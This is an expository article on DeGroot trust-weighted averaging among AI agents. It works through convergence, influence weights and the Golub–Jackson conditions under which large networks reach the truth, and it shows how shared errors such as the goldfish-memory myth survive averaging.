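# Does trust-weighted averaging among AI agents converge on true claims?

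## Repeated averaging of beliefs and the question of truth

DeGroot updating is a mathematical model of how a group forms a common opinion. Each member holds a belief, expressed as a number, and in every round replaces it with a weighted average of the beliefs it hears, giving more weight to the sources it trusts more. Economists, sociologists and engineers have studied the model for decades. It gives a first description of what may happen when AI agents read and reuse one another's output.

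Suppose three language-model agents are preparing a fact sheet about pet fish, and one of the claims they consider is the popular myth that a goldfish has a three-second memory. Agent 1 drafts the sheet and relies equally on agents 2 and 3 when revising. Agent 2 edits the draft and adopts agent 1's view. Agent 3 answers readers' questions and adopts whatever view agent 2 last held. None of them looks up a study of goldfish. After enough rounds all three agree, but they may agree on the myth. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) put small open models through exchanges of this kind, and with some models, the groups became confident of false claims.

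### The rule

Write p_i(t) for agent i's belief after round t. For a yes-or-no claim this is the probability, between 0 and 1, that the agent gives to the claim. The trust weight T_ij is the share of attention that agent i gives agent j when averaging. No weight is negative, and each agent's weights sum to 1. The trust matrix T is the table of all these weights, with one row for each listening agent. For the three goldfish agents it looks like this:

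| Listening agent | Weight on agent 1 | Weight on agent 2 | Weight on agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Agent 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The matrix itself is an example from Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, the paper that turned the model towards the question of truth. Agent i's new belief is the sum, over all agents j, of T_ij times p_j(t−1). For the whole group at once:

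p(t) = T p(t−1)

The weights stay the same in every round, so the beliefs after t rounds are Tᵗp(0), where p(0) is the vector of starting beliefs. An agent can listen to another that ignores it, as agent 3 does with agent 2.

Language models do not follow this rule exactly. Dhayalkar measured many updates that fell outside the range of the opinions being averaged, and *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) found that networked models reached a different consensus from the one the rule predicts. The rule is still a useful benchmark because anyone can calculate exactly what outcome it produces and why.

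Repeated averaging was developed to study social power and later to help experts agree, and neither aim requires the group to be right. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) traces it to the social psychologist John French, who in 1956 described people taking the plain mean of every opinion they could see, including their own. French wanted to measure a person's ability to steer what the group concludes. He stated conditions for consensus without proving them, and the mathematician Frank Harary later corrected and proved them. In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot allowed any set of weights and offered the procedure to panels of experts who wanted to merge their probability estimates. Earlier work had defined the merged estimate as the equilibrium of a betting game, which required solving an optimisation problem. Averaging was much simpler, and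 experts needed to know only the opinions of the colleagues they trusted.

### When beliefs settle

An average always lies between the lowest and highest numbers being averaged, so under DeGroot updating the gap between the most and least confident agents never widens. Whether the gap closes depends on who listens to whom, and Golub and Jackson give two conditions that together guarantee that it closes.

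The first is that every agent attends to every other, directly or through intermediaries. A network with this property is called "strongly connected". Without it, two groups that ignore each other can settle on different numbers.

The second condition, aperiodicity, prevents beliefs from cycling forever. Suppose two agents each give all their weight to the other, one starting at 0.9 and the other at 0.3. They swap beliefs every round and never settle. Whether beliefs settle depends on the lengths of the network's cycles, where a cycle is a chain of weights that leads from an agent back to itself. Every cycle in this example has an even length. Beliefs settle if the cycle lengths have no common divisor larger than 1. It is enough for one agent to give itself some weight, because this creates a cycle of length 1. If the agent that starts at 0.9 splits its weight equally between itself and its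 partner, both agents' beliefs settle at 0.70.

The goldfish agents' beliefs converge even though no agent gives itself any weight. Agents 1 and 2 listen to each other, which makes a cycle of length 2. Agent 1 also listens to agent 3, which listens to agent 2, which listens to agent 1, making a cycle of length 3. If agent 3 listened to agent 1 instead of agent 2, every cycle would have even length. With agent 1 starting at 0.9, agent 2 at 0.3 and agent 3 at 0.6, agent 1 would then alternate between 0.9 and 0.45 forever.

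Consensus does not require the network to be strongly connected. According to the tutorial, the whole network reaches consensus from any starting beliefs if and only if it contains a single closed group and that group is aperiodic. A closed group is a set of agents that all reach one another by paths of attention and give no weight to anyone outside the set. Whether the network meets this condition depends only on which weights are zero, not on the sizes of the others. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar (2010), in *Opinion Dynamics and Learning in Social Networks*, describe such assumptions as fairly weak and criticize the model for leaving so little room for lasting disagreement. Agreement among such agents is also poor evidence for a claim, because they would very likely have agreed whether or not it was true.

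### Whose starting belief counts

The agents settle on a weighted average of their initial beliefs. Mossel and Tamuz (2014), in *Opinion Exchange Dynamics*, explain this with a random walk that starts at any agent. Each step goes from a listener to one of the agents it listens to, with probability equal to the trust weight. An agent's belief after t rounds is the average initial belief of the agents where t-step walks from it end. When both conditions hold, a long walk ends at agent i with the same probability wherever it started. That probability is agent i's influence, s_i, which is the weight its initial belief carries in the final consensus.

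Golub and Jackson find the influences with a short argument. Call the row of influences s, so that the consensus is s p(0). Now let the group run one round and treat the result, T p(0), as a fresh set of starting beliefs. The group is still heading for the same consensus, so s T p(0) must equal s p(0). This has to hold for every possible set of starting beliefs, and it can do so only if

s = sT

The vector s is a left eigenvector of T with eigenvalue 1, scaled so that its entries sum to 1. Each entry s_j is the sum over all i of s_i times T_ij, so an agent is influential if influential agents trust it. Google's PageRank scores web pages in nearly the same way, with links in place of trust.

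For the goldfish agents the equation gives three lines. Only agent 2 listens to agent 1, and with all its weight, so s_1 = s_2. Agent 3 gets half of agent 1's attention and nobody else's, so s_3 = s_1/2. Agent 2 gets the other half of agent 1's attention and all of agent 3's, so s_2 = s_1/2 + s_3, which agrees with the first two lines. The influences must sum to 1, and they are therefore 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5. With the same starting beliefs as before, the rounds run as follows:

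| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.900 | 0.300 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.900 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.600 | 0.450 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.675 | 0.600 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 0.525 | 0.675 | 0.600 |
| 8 | 0.619 | 0.581 | 0.600 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |

The limit is 2/5 of 0.9, plus 2/5 of 0.3, plus 1/5 of 0.6, which comes to 0.60. It equals the plain mean of the three numbers only by coincidence. If agents 1 and 3 swap starting beliefs, so that agent 1 starts at 0.6 and agent 3 at 0.9, the plain mean is still 0.60, but the consensus drops to 0.54 because agent 1's place in the network gives it twice the weight of agent 3.

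French's version of the model shows the same dependence on position. The tutorial works through an example with three agents in a line, where each end agent averages its own belief with the middle agent's, and the middle agent averages all three. Their influences are 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. In networks like this, where attention is mutual and every agent divides it equally, an agent's influence is proportional to the number of agents it listens to, including itself. The middle agent therefore has the most influence because of its position, regardless of how much it knows.

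### One sensible round, then double counting

For a single round, averaging can be exactly the right thing to do. Suppose that each starting belief equals the true value plus some random error, that the errors are independent of one another, and that they follow a normal distribution. An agent that hears several such beliefs should, by Bayes' rule, average them in proportion to their precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. The trust weight T_ij is then the precision that agent i assigns to agent j, divided by the total precision it assigns to all its sources. A source with half the error variance of another gets twice the weight. (The agent may of course misjudge these precisions.)

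This justification no longer holds from the second round on, because the agents' beliefs now partly derive from the same initial beliefs. In round 1 of the goldfish table, agent 2 adopts agent 1's belief of 0.9. In round 2, agent 1 averages agent 2's 0.9 with agent 3's 0.3 as though the two were independent, but the 0.9 is agent 1's own initial belief. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias". They show that it makes a person's influence depend on how well connected they are, as well as on accuracy. If the three goldfish agents were equally reliable to begin with, a statistician would give each a weight of one third, but repeated averaging gives agent 3 only a fifth.

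Acemoglu and Ozdaglar describe an extreme case in which one agent listens to another that never changes its mind. If the listener starts at 0.3, the other agent stays at 0.9, and the listener weights the two beliefs equally, it holds 0.6 after one round. That is the best estimate if both starting beliefs were equally precise. The other agent has nothing more to teach it, but the listener keeps averaging, moves to 0.75 and then 0.825, and eventually approaches 0.9. By the third round, the other agent's single piece of evidence carries seven eighths of the weight, only because the listener has heard it three times.

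A more careful agent would change its weights as it learned where its neighbours' beliefs came from. In another model that Acemoglu and Ozdaglar discuss, messages carry a tag for each piece of information, so a listener can recognise and ignore repeats. A DeGroot agent passes on only a number, with no tags. Golub and Jackson defend this cruder rule by arguing that fully rational tracking of information becomes infeasible in a large network, and that agents with simple habits may sometimes reach the same answer without it. That seems a fair defence of the rule as a description of behaviour, but it does not make the repeated evidence any stronger.

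### Agreement, speed and truth

The consensus of 0.60 in the goldfish example depends only on the trust matrix and the starting beliefs, so the same matrix and beliefs would have produced 0.60 for a true claim. Evidence may well have shaped those starting beliefs. Agent 2, for example, perhaps began at 0.3 because its training data included a debunking of the myth. But that debunking affects the consensus through agent 2's weight of 2/5, which depends on which agents trust agent 2, not on the quality of the debunking.

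Whether the agents agree, how fast they agree, and whether the belief they agree on is true are three separate questions. The two conditions above settle the first. The speed depends mainly on λ₂, the trust matrix's second-largest eigenvalue in absolute value. *Opinion Dynamics* (2025), an overview of the field, bounds the settling time by a multiple of 1/log(1/|λ₂|), so agreement can take very long when |λ₂| is close to 1. For the goldfish agents, |λ₂| is about 0.71, and the gap between the highest and lowest belief falls to a quarter of its size every four rounds.

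How fast agents reach agreement has no bearing on whether they agree on the truth. Golub and Jackson contrast two extreme societies that can both agree after one round. If everybody listens to a single agent, the society adopts that agent's whole error. If everybody gives equal weight to everybody, the errors mostly cancel, provided the society is large and the errors are independent. Golub and Jackson show more generally that a growing network of agents with independent, unbiased errors approaches the truth exactly when the influence of its most influential agent shrinks to zero.

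The model does not include verified outcomes. A verified outcome is a check of a claim against something other than the agents' own opinions, such as a known answer, the result of running code against its tests, or the event a forecast was about. Another agent's agreement is not a verified outcome, and neither is a high trust weight based only on other agents' opinions.

Suppose the whole group has settled at 0.60, and agent 1 then looks up the research on goldfish and drops its belief to 0.02. Agents 2 and 3 have not read the research, and agent 1 gives its own finding no weight in the next round, so the group converges on about 0.37. If agent 3 had read the research instead, the new consensus would be 0.48. The research would count in full only if the agent that read it kept its new belief and the others trusted that agent more for having read it, and DeGroot updating with these weights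 does not ensure either.

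## Theory: when a large network of averagers reaches the truth

A consensus built from imperfect starting beliefs will almost always miss the true value. Golub and Jackson ask whether this error shrinks towards zero as the network grows, and call a growing sequence of networks "wise" if it does.

### The setting

The theory is easiest to follow when the agents are estimating a quantity, such as the share of trained goldfish that still respond to a signal after a month. Suppose the true share, μ, is 0.7 (an invented figure). Each agent starts with a belief between 0 and 1 that equals μ plus an error.

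Golub and Jackson assume that each agent's error has an average of zero, so no agent tends to start too high or too low. The errors within each network are independent, and each has a variance of at least σ², a fixed number above zero. Some agents may still be much better informed than others, but the minimum variance excludes agents whose starting beliefs are virtually certain. Without that minimum, a network's agents could reach the truth just by trusting one agent that already knew it.

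The trust weights are fixed, as before, and beliefs in each network eventually settle. The first limit keeps the number of agents, n, constant and lets the rounds run forever, which gives that network's final beliefs. The second limit, taken afterward, lets n grow along a sequence of ever larger networks, each with its own trust matrix. The sequence is wise if, for any margin of error, however small, the probability that at least one agent's final belief misses μ by more than that margin goes to zero as n grows.

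### Why the largest influence decides

Golub and Jackson give the exact form of the previous section's result in Proposition 2: the sequence of networks is wise if and only if the largest influence of any one agent tends to zero as the number of agents, n, grows.

The reason lies in the variance of a weighted average. Since the influences add up to 1, the true value passes through unchanged and the consensus misses it by

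s_1 e_1 + s_2 e_2 + … + s_n e_n

where e_i is agent i's starting error. Independent errors partly cancel, and the variance of this sum is the sum of each error's variance times the square of its influence. If every error has variance σ², the variance of the consensus is

σ² (s_1² + s_2² + … + s_n²)

With equal influences of 1/n, the bracketed term is 1/n, as for a plain mean. With unequal influences, it is larger. The three agents in the earlier goldfish example have influences of 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5, so the term is 0.36. Their weighted average is therefore as accurate as a plain mean of about 2.8 agents (1/0.36).

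The bracket is at least the square of the largest influence, since that square is one of its terms. It is at most the largest influence, because replacing one factor in each square with the largest influence gives that influence times the sum of all the influences, which is 1. The bracket therefore goes to zero exactly when the largest influence does.

Suppose no agent has an influence above 0.01. A belief between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the variance of the consensus is at most 0.0025. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the chance of a large miss by the variance divided by the square of the miss, so the consensus has at most a 1 in 16 chance of being more than 0.2 away from the truth. The real chance is usually much lower. If one agent keeps an influence of 0.3 however many agents join, the variance never falls below 0.09σ².

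The condition involves only the trust matrix, so a sequence of networks is wise either for every set of starting errors that meets the assumptions or for none. The condition does not require the trusted agents to be the accurate ones. If 100 agents have equal influence, and one has an error variance of 0.01σ², where σ² here is the error variance of each of the other 99, the consensus has a variance of about 0.0099σ². Weighting by precision would give about 0.0050σ², so ignoring the expert's greater accuracy roughly doubles the variance. But both variances go to zero as the network grows, so both networks count as wise, even though only one gives the expert more weight.

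### Networks with equal, mutual attention

If attention is mutual and each agent divides its attention equally among its neighbours, an agent's influence is its degree divided by the sum of all degrees. An agent's degree is its number of neighbours, including itself if it gives itself weight. Golub and Jackson show that wisdom fails in such networks only if some agent's share of the total degree does not shrink to zero as the network grows.

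French's line of three agents, in which the middle agent has an influence of 3/7, is the smallest case of a star, a network in which one hub exchanges beliefs with everybody and the others only with the hub. With n agents, the hub has degree n and each of the others has degree 2, so the hub's influence is n/(3n − 2). That is 0.34 for 100 agents and approaches one third as n grows, so a growing star is never wise. In a ring, where each agent listens to itself and one neighbour on each side, every agent's influence is 1/n, so a growing ring is wise.

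An agent can have many neighbours without preventing a large network from reaching the truth. If 999 agents have 500 neighbours each and one agent has all 1,000, that agent has only about 0.2% of the total influence.

Bullo, Fagnani and Franci (2019), in *Finite-time influence systems and the Wisdom of Crowd effect*, apply the degree rule to networks that grow by "preferential attachment", in which newcomers prefer to link to agents that already have many links. If an agent's chance of gaining a link is proportional to its degree, the network is wise, because the biggest hub's degree grows only about as fast as the square root of n, while the total degree grows in proportion to n. The network is no longer wise if the preference is stronger than proportional.

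### Prominent groups

Real attention is often one-sided, and degree is then not a reliable guide. For general networks, Golub and Jackson call a group prominent if, after some number of rounds, every agent outside it gives the group some weight, directly or through intermediaries. The group's prominence, π, is the smallest weight any outsider gives it after that many rounds. They prove (Proposition 3) that a sequence of networks cannot be wise if it always contains a prominent group whose size stays below a fixed limit and whose prominence stays above a fixed positive number.

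Their intuition uses an example in which the true value is 0, everyone in the group starts at 1, and everyone outside it starts at 0. If each outsider gives the group at least 10% of their weight directly, every outsider's belief is at least 0.1 after one round. In a large network, nearly everybody is now wrong, so only the group's own members could bring the network back to 0. But a group with enough influence to do that also had enough to pull the network away in the first place. Either way, a few wrong starting beliefs have moved the consensus away from the truth.

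The same argument gives a floor under the group's influence. Write s_B for the group's combined influence. The outsiders hold the remaining 1 − s_B, and at least a fraction π of that flows to the group. So s_B is at least π(1 − s_B), which rearranges to

s_B ≥ π / (1 + π)

A group of five with π = 0.1 has a combined influence of at least 9.1%, whether the network has a hundred agents or a million. At least one member of the group therefore has an influence of 1.8% or more.

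An unwise network keeps some error however large it grows, but that error can be small enough to be acceptable. If the five agents' influence is exactly at the floor and shared equally among them, their errors alone give the consensus a typical error (standard deviation) of about 4% of one agent's starting error. The remaining error may also be far larger, since the formula gives only a minimum.

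Averagers are easier to mislead than rational agents. Golub and Jackson compare their result with a model by Daron Acemoglu, Munther Dahleh, Ilan Lobel and Asuman Ozdaglar, in which rational agents each decide once, in sequence, after seeing some earlier decisions. In that model, a small group prevents learning only if it is the sole source of information for infinitely many other agents. Among averagers, a small group prevents learning if everyone gives it a little weight.

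*Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* (Golub, 2025) states that the absence of prominent groups is sufficient as well as necessary for wisdom. After enough rounds, the weight that every agent effectively gives agent i is close to s_i, so any agent with lasting influence is a prominent group of one. There is no upper limit on how many rounds this can take. Golub considers the result useful mainly for quickly ruling wisdom out, because finding one prominent group is enough to do so, while showing that none exists could mean checking every power of the trust matrix.

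### A leader that everybody follows

Golub and Jackson give two examples of unwise networks that fail for different reasons. One has a single leader. The leader keeps a weight of 1 − δ on its own belief and spreads δ evenly over all the followers. Each follower keeps ε on its own belief and gives 1 − ε to the leader. The leader's influence is

s_1 = (1 − ε) / (1 − ε + δ)

The number of followers does not appear in this formula. With δ and ε both at 0.5, the leader holds half of all influence and the followers share the other half, whether there are ten of them or a million. The variance of the consensus is 0.25σ² from the leader plus a remainder from the followers that shrinks as their number grows. The variance therefore never falls below a quarter of one starting belief's variance, so even an enormous network of this kind is no more accurate than a plain mean of four agents.

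Less attention from followers does not necessarily weaken a leader. If every follower gives the leader only 1% of its weight, and the leader gives the followers only 1% of its own, the leader's influence is still one half, because its opinion is now much harder to move. If the leader instead gives out 50%, its influence drops to about 2%. For the network to become wise, the weight each follower gives the leader must approach zero relative to the weight the leader gives out. This can happen even if every follower still listens to the same leader.

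### A chain with an influential end

The other example has no agent that everybody listens to. The agents form a line, and each gives weight 1 − δ to the agent before it and δ to the agent after it. The first agent has nobody before it, so it keeps 1 − δ on its own belief. The last agent likewise keeps δ on its own.

With δ = 0.2, agent 2 is the only other agent that listens to agent 1, yet each agent has exactly a quarter of the influence of the agent before it. As the chain grows, agent 1's influence tends to 0.75, agent 2's to about 0.19 and agent 3's to about 0.05. The tenth agent has less than a hundred-thousandth of the total.

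The random walk from the previous section, which traces where a belief came from, explains why. At each step it moves towards the front of the chain four times out of five, so wherever it starts, it ends up near agent 1 and stays there. A line of editors who each rely mostly on the previous editor's version would have the same structure, and whoever wrote the first draft would determine nearly all of the final text.

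The table gives the variance of the consensus in each network as a multiple of the variance of one starting belief.

| Number of agents | Plain mean | Leader network | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.278 | 0.600 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.253 | 0.600 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.250 | 0.600 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.250 | 0.600 |

The chain does worse than the leader network even though no agent in it has more than two listeners. Counting an agent's direct listeners, or even its listeners' listeners, can therefore badly underestimate its influence. In a chain of n agents, agent 1 is not prominent until n − 1 rounds have passed, because its influence takes that long to reach the last agent.

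### Two conditions that together guarantee wisdom

Golub and Jackson found two conditions on the trust matrix that together exclude both kinds of failure. They call these conditions balance and minimal out-dispersion.

Balance requires that, as the network grows, the ratio of the total weight a group receives from outsiders to the total weight it gives them stay bounded for all small groups. "Small" means within some size limit that also grows without bound, though it may grow extremely slowly. The leader network violates balance. With 1,000 followers and the weights above, the leader receives a total weight of 500 from its followers and gives them 0.5, a ratio of 1,000, and the ratio keeps rising as followers join.

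The size limit has to grow because influence may collect in a group rather than in one agent. If balance covered only groups of up to, say, 50 agents, some unwise networks would satisfy it.

The chain satisfies balance. Its first agent receives a weight of 0.8 from agent 2 and gives back 0.2, a ratio of 4, and no group in the chain has a higher ratio. But the chain lacks minimal out-dispersion, which requires small groups to listen widely. There must be a minimum group size, q, and a minimum weight, r, such that every group of at least q agents that stays bounded in size gives more than r in total to any set containing nearly all of the network, once the network is large enough. In the chain, the first q agents listen only to themselves and to agent q + 1, so they give no weight to the thousands of agents further along.

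Minimal out-dispersion is not sufficient on its own either. Golub and Jackson show this by treating two rounds of averaging in the leader network as one. The influences stay the same, so the network is still unwise. But followers now hear one another through the leader, and each gives about a quarter of its weight to the other followers. The network therefore satisfies minimal out-dispersion but still violates balance.

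Theorem 1 is that any sequence of networks with both properties is wise. The proof begins with an accounting rule. Divide the agents into a group H and the rest, L. For each agent in H, multiply its influence by the weight it gives to L, and add up the results. Do the same in the other direction. Because s = sT, the two totals are always equal:

Σ_{i in H} s_i × (weight i gives to L) = Σ_{i in L} s_i × (weight i gives to H)

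In the long chain, take agent 1 as H. Agent 1 has an influence of 0.75 and gives 0.2 of its trust to agent 2, so one side is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15. Agent 2 has an influence of 0.1875 and gives 0.8 of its trust to agent 1, so the other side is 0.1875 × 0.8, which is also 0.15.

Now rank the agents from most to least influential, and suppose that exactly k of them, the set H, keep some influence as the network grows, while everyone else's shrinks to zero. The left side is at least the k-th agent's influence times all the weight H gives out. The right side is at most the next agent's influence times all the weight H receives. By balance, the weight H receives is at most a fixed multiple of the weight it gives out, so the k-th agent's influence is at most a fixed multiple of the next agent's. Since the next agent's influence shrinks to zero, the k-th agent's must too, which contradicts the supposition.

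The argument needs a sharp drop in influence somewhere in the ranking, and the chain has no such drop. Its influences fall by a factor of 4 at each step, exactly the limit that balance allows, and every agent near the front keeps some influence forever. This is where minimal out-dispersion comes in. Choose a larger group H made up of the top k(n) agents, where k(n) grows with the network but remains a vanishing share of it. It is possible to choose k(n) so that k(n) times the influence of the agent ranked k(n) goes to zero. (Otherwise the influences would fall off no faster than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and that series adds up to more than any finite total.)

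Minimal out-dispersion means that the top q agents give total trust of at least r to the rest of the network. The left side of the accounting rule is therefore at least r times the influence of the agent ranked q. The group gives out at most k(n) in total, because each member gives at most 1. Balance then limits the trust it receives to a fixed multiple of k(n). All of that trust comes from agents ranked below k(n), so the right side goes to zero. The influence of the agent ranked q therefore also goes to zero. At most q − 1 agents can keep any influence, so there is a sharp drop after all, and the earlier argument finishes the proof.

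Golub and Jackson admit that both conditions can be hard to check for a given sequence of networks. They also prove that a condition on incoming weight can replace minimal out-dispersion. Under this condition, no small neighbourhood may supply a group with as much weight as the group gives out. According to Golub, nobody yet has conditions that are both exact and easy to interpret. The theory is even less complete for rules other than weighted averaging. Golub describes a conjecture that a form of wisdom should survive in large random networks for a broad class of such rules, because no agent's position is special. Recent work proves this only under technical assumptions that several important models of social networks would not satisfy. This gap matters for language models because they don't average beliefs exactly.

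### Fast agreement and true agreement

The second-largest eigenvalue, λ₂, sets the speed of agreement. For nearly all trust matrices, we can write the starting beliefs as a sum of patterns, and each round of averaging multiplies each pattern by a fixed number, its eigenvalue. The pattern in which everyone agrees has eigenvalue 1, so it survives every round and becomes the consensus. The other patterns are forms of disagreement, and they shrink. The one with eigenvalue λ₂, the closest to 1 in absolute value, shrinks most slowly, so it eventually accounts for nearly all the remaining disagreement.

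Suppose a network has two equally large camps, and each agent gives 99% of its weight evenly to its own camp and 1% evenly to the other. The lasting disagreement is between the two camps' averages, and λ₂ is 0.98. If one camp averages 0.8 and the other 0.6, the gap of 0.2 shrinks by 2% a round and takes about 34 rounds to halve. Golub and Jackson note that insular groups generally slow agreement, and narrow bridges between parts of a network do too. But the network in this example is still wise, because every agent has the same influence, 1/n.

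To the two one-round societies from the previous section, Golub and Jackson add two slow ones, so that every combination of speed and truth occurs. Here each agent in the slow networks keeps 99% of its weight on its own belief:

| How agents divide their weight | λ₂ | Speed of agreement | Wise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally among everybody | 0 | One round | Yes |
| All on one agent | 0 | One round | No |
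| 99% on themselves, the rest equally among everybody | 0.99 | 69 rounds to halve disagreement | Yes |
| 99% on themselves, the rest on one agent | 0.99 | 69 rounds to halve disagreement | No |

Speed does matter in another way, because the theorem describes beliefs after unlimited rounds, while any real exchange stops at some point and large networks often need many rounds to settle. Bullo and colleagues therefore reverse the order of the limits. They fix the number of rounds, let the network grow, and ask whether the average belief across all agents approaches the truth. They find that a network can pass this test and fail Golub and Jackson's, or the reverse.

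In a long enough chain, the average belief stays accurate for any fixed number of rounds, but it becomes inaccurate in the end. In a chain of 1,000 agents, the average belief after ten rounds is almost as accurate as it was at the start, because agent 1's belief has reached only the few agents nearest to it. Agents further along become more accurate for a while. By round 700, agent 500 has blended many starting beliefs from the agents ahead of it, and the variance of its belief has dropped to about 0.03σ². Agent 1's belief then gains weight in the blend and the variance climbs to 0.6σ², so agent 500 would have been more accurate if it had stopped updating before the climb.

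The opposite case is also easy to build. Suppose 500 agents average one another's beliefs equally, and another 500 copy agent 1, who belongs to the first group. After one round, half the network holds agent 1's starting belief, including its error, and the average belief has a variance of about 0.25σ². A second round corrects this, because agent 1 now holds the average of its own group and the copiers adopt it. Whether further discussion improves or reduces accuracy therefore depends on the network, and we can't tell which is happening just by observing that beliefs are converging.

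### Getting the best answer from a small group

A network can be wise in Golub and Jackson's sense without making the best use of its information at any particular size. DeMarzo and colleagues had earlier asked the more demanding question of when a fixed group of averagers reaches the best estimate its starting beliefs allow. If the agents are equally accurate, that estimate is the plain mean, so every agent must have exactly the same influence.

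Brandts, Giritligil and Weber (2015), in *An experimental study of persuasion bias and social influence in networks*, state that when agents treat all their sources as equally precise, the group reaches the best estimate if and only if the weights each agent receives, including its own weight on itself, add up to 1. The weights each agent gives also add up to 1, so each agent must receive as much as it gives. This "balance" is far stricter than Golub and Jackson's condition of the same name, which only stops small groups from receiving infinitely more weight than they give.

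Four agents in a ring, each listening to itself and its two neighbours, meet the condition, and each has an influence of 25%. Brandts and colleagues compare the ring with an uneven network of four:

| Agent | Listens to itself and | Total weight received | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.42 | 38% |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 0.58 | 7% |
| 3 | 1, 2 and 4 | 0.92 | 19% |
| 4 | 1 and 3 | 1.08 | 36% |

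Agents 3 and 4 each have two listeners besides themselves, but agent 4 has nearly twice the influence because one of its listeners is agent 1, which every agent listens to. The variance of the consensus is 0.314σ², against 0.25σ² for the ring, so the network in effect loses most of one agent's information.

Golub and Jackson call this a "knife-edge" restriction because even the slightest change to one weight can break it. *Bayesian Heuristics for Group Decisions* (2016) gives a similarly strict condition for agents that repeatedly apply a one-round Bayesian update. Roughly, the total evidence held by an agent's sources must be the same for every agent in the network, and so must the total held by its listeners.

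A large network that misses the exact condition usually loses little accuracy. Suppose half the agents have twice the influence of the other half. The network violates the condition at every size, yet the variance of its consensus is only 11% higher than that of a plain mean, so 1,000 agents are as accurate as 900 with equal influence. The variance still goes to zero as the network grows. Golub and Jackson are more hopeful about simple averaging than earlier economists were because they require that the error eventually vanish, while the earlier economists required perfect use of the evidence. Their theorem is much less reassuring for a team of four or five agents, whose consensus keeps a fifth to a quarter of one agent's error variance even with equal influences.

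### Cancelling noise and telling true from false

This theorem assumes that every starting belief is centred on the truth, μ. The network only has to spread influence widely enough for averaging to cancel the independent errors around μ.

Suppose 1,000 agents with equal influence start with estimates scattered around 0.1 instead of 0.7, because they all learned about goldfish from texts that repeat the myth. With this shared error, the same trust matrix leads them to a consensus very near 0.1, as quickly as it would have led them to one near 0.7. A wise network therefore brings its members close to whatever value their starting beliefs are centred on, whether or not that value is accurate.

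## Theory: shared errors, yes-or-no claims and agents that do not update

The thousand agents that learned about goldfish from texts repeating the myth settle near 0.1 because averaging cannot remove an error that everybody has in common. Suppose each starting belief equals μ + b + e_i, where the bias b is the same for every agent and the errors e_i are independent. The influences add up to 1, so the consensus is

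μ + b + s_1 e_1 + s_2 e_2 + … + s_n e_n

In a wise network, independent errors average out as the number of agents grows, but the shared bias b remains. Here μ is 0.7 and b is −0.6, so adding another million agents with the same bias would only bring the consensus closer to μ + b = 0.1. If only some agents have the bias, it shifts the consensus in proportion to their influence. For example, agents that start 0.6 too low and hold 40% of the influence lower the consensus by 0.24.

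### Partly shared errors

Agents may also have only part of their error in common. Let r be the correlation between any two agents' errors, so that r = 0 means independent errors and r = 1 means that all agents make the same error. If each error has variance σ², each pair of errors has covariance rσ², and the variance of the consensus is

σ² × (sum of all s_i²) + rσ² × (sum of all s_i s_j with i ≠ j)

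The squares and the cross-products together make up the square of the total influence, which is 1. The cross-products therefore sum to 1 minus the squares, and the variance becomes

σ² [r + (1 − r)(s_1² + s_2² + … + s_n²)]

The second term goes to zero in a wise network, but the first does not depend on the network. The table shows how many independent agents would give a plain mean as accurate as the consensus of n equally influential agents.

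| Number of agents | r = 0 | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 3.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 3.3 |

If the correlation between any two agents' errors is r, a group of any size is equivalent to at most 1/r independent agents. With r = 0.3, a thousand agents are equivalent to about 3.3 independent ones, and ten agents are enough to get most of that benefit. The shape of the network also matters less when agents share errors. Giving one leader half the influence reduces a thousand independent agents to the equivalent of four, but at r = 0.3 it only reduces the equivalent number from 3.3 to 2.1.

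Correlated errors do less harm when they are confined to small groups. If the thousand agents form a hundred groups of ten, and their errors have a correlation of 0.3 within each group and none between groups, they are still equivalent to about 270 independent agents. The ceiling comes from errors shared across the whole network, which might occur among language models trained on much the same text.

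A common source can produce such errors even when every agent also does some work of its own. In an example from Dasaratha, Golub and Hak (2019), in *Social Learning in a Dynamic Environment*, many media outlets each combine their own independent evidence with a report from one source, and the public reads only the outlets. If each outlet gives its own evidence a weight of w, the average over many outlets is close to

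w × (truth) + (1 − w) × (source's report)

Averaging cancels the outlets' own errors but not the source's error. If the true value is 0.7, the source reports 0.1 and w = 0.5, the public's estimate ends up at 0.4.

Careful readers could do better if the outlets differed in how much they relied on the source. Suppose half of the outlets give their own evidence a weight of 0.8 and the other half give theirs 0.5. The two groups then average 0.58 and 0.40. Readers who know the weights can solve two equations for the two unknowns, the truth and the source's value, and find that the truth is 0.7. This solution weights the better-informed group's average by about 1.67 and the other group's by −0.67. No DeGroot agent can make this correction, because trust weights cannot be negative.

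### Claims that are either true or false

The theorem does not apply as it stands to a yes-or-no claim. If the claim is true, μ is 1, and beliefs that never exceed 1 can average 1 only if all of them are exactly 1. Their variance is then zero, but Golub and Jackson require a positive minimum variance, so their assumptions contradict one another. The same contradiction arises when the claim is false and μ is 0.

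We can fix this by letting μ stand for the mean starting belief instead of the truth. A wise network still brings everyone close to μ, and a threshold then turns the consensus into a verdict, for instance "true" above 0.5 and "false" below it. In a large network, the verdict is almost certainly right if μ is on the correct side of the threshold and almost certainly wrong if it is on the other side.

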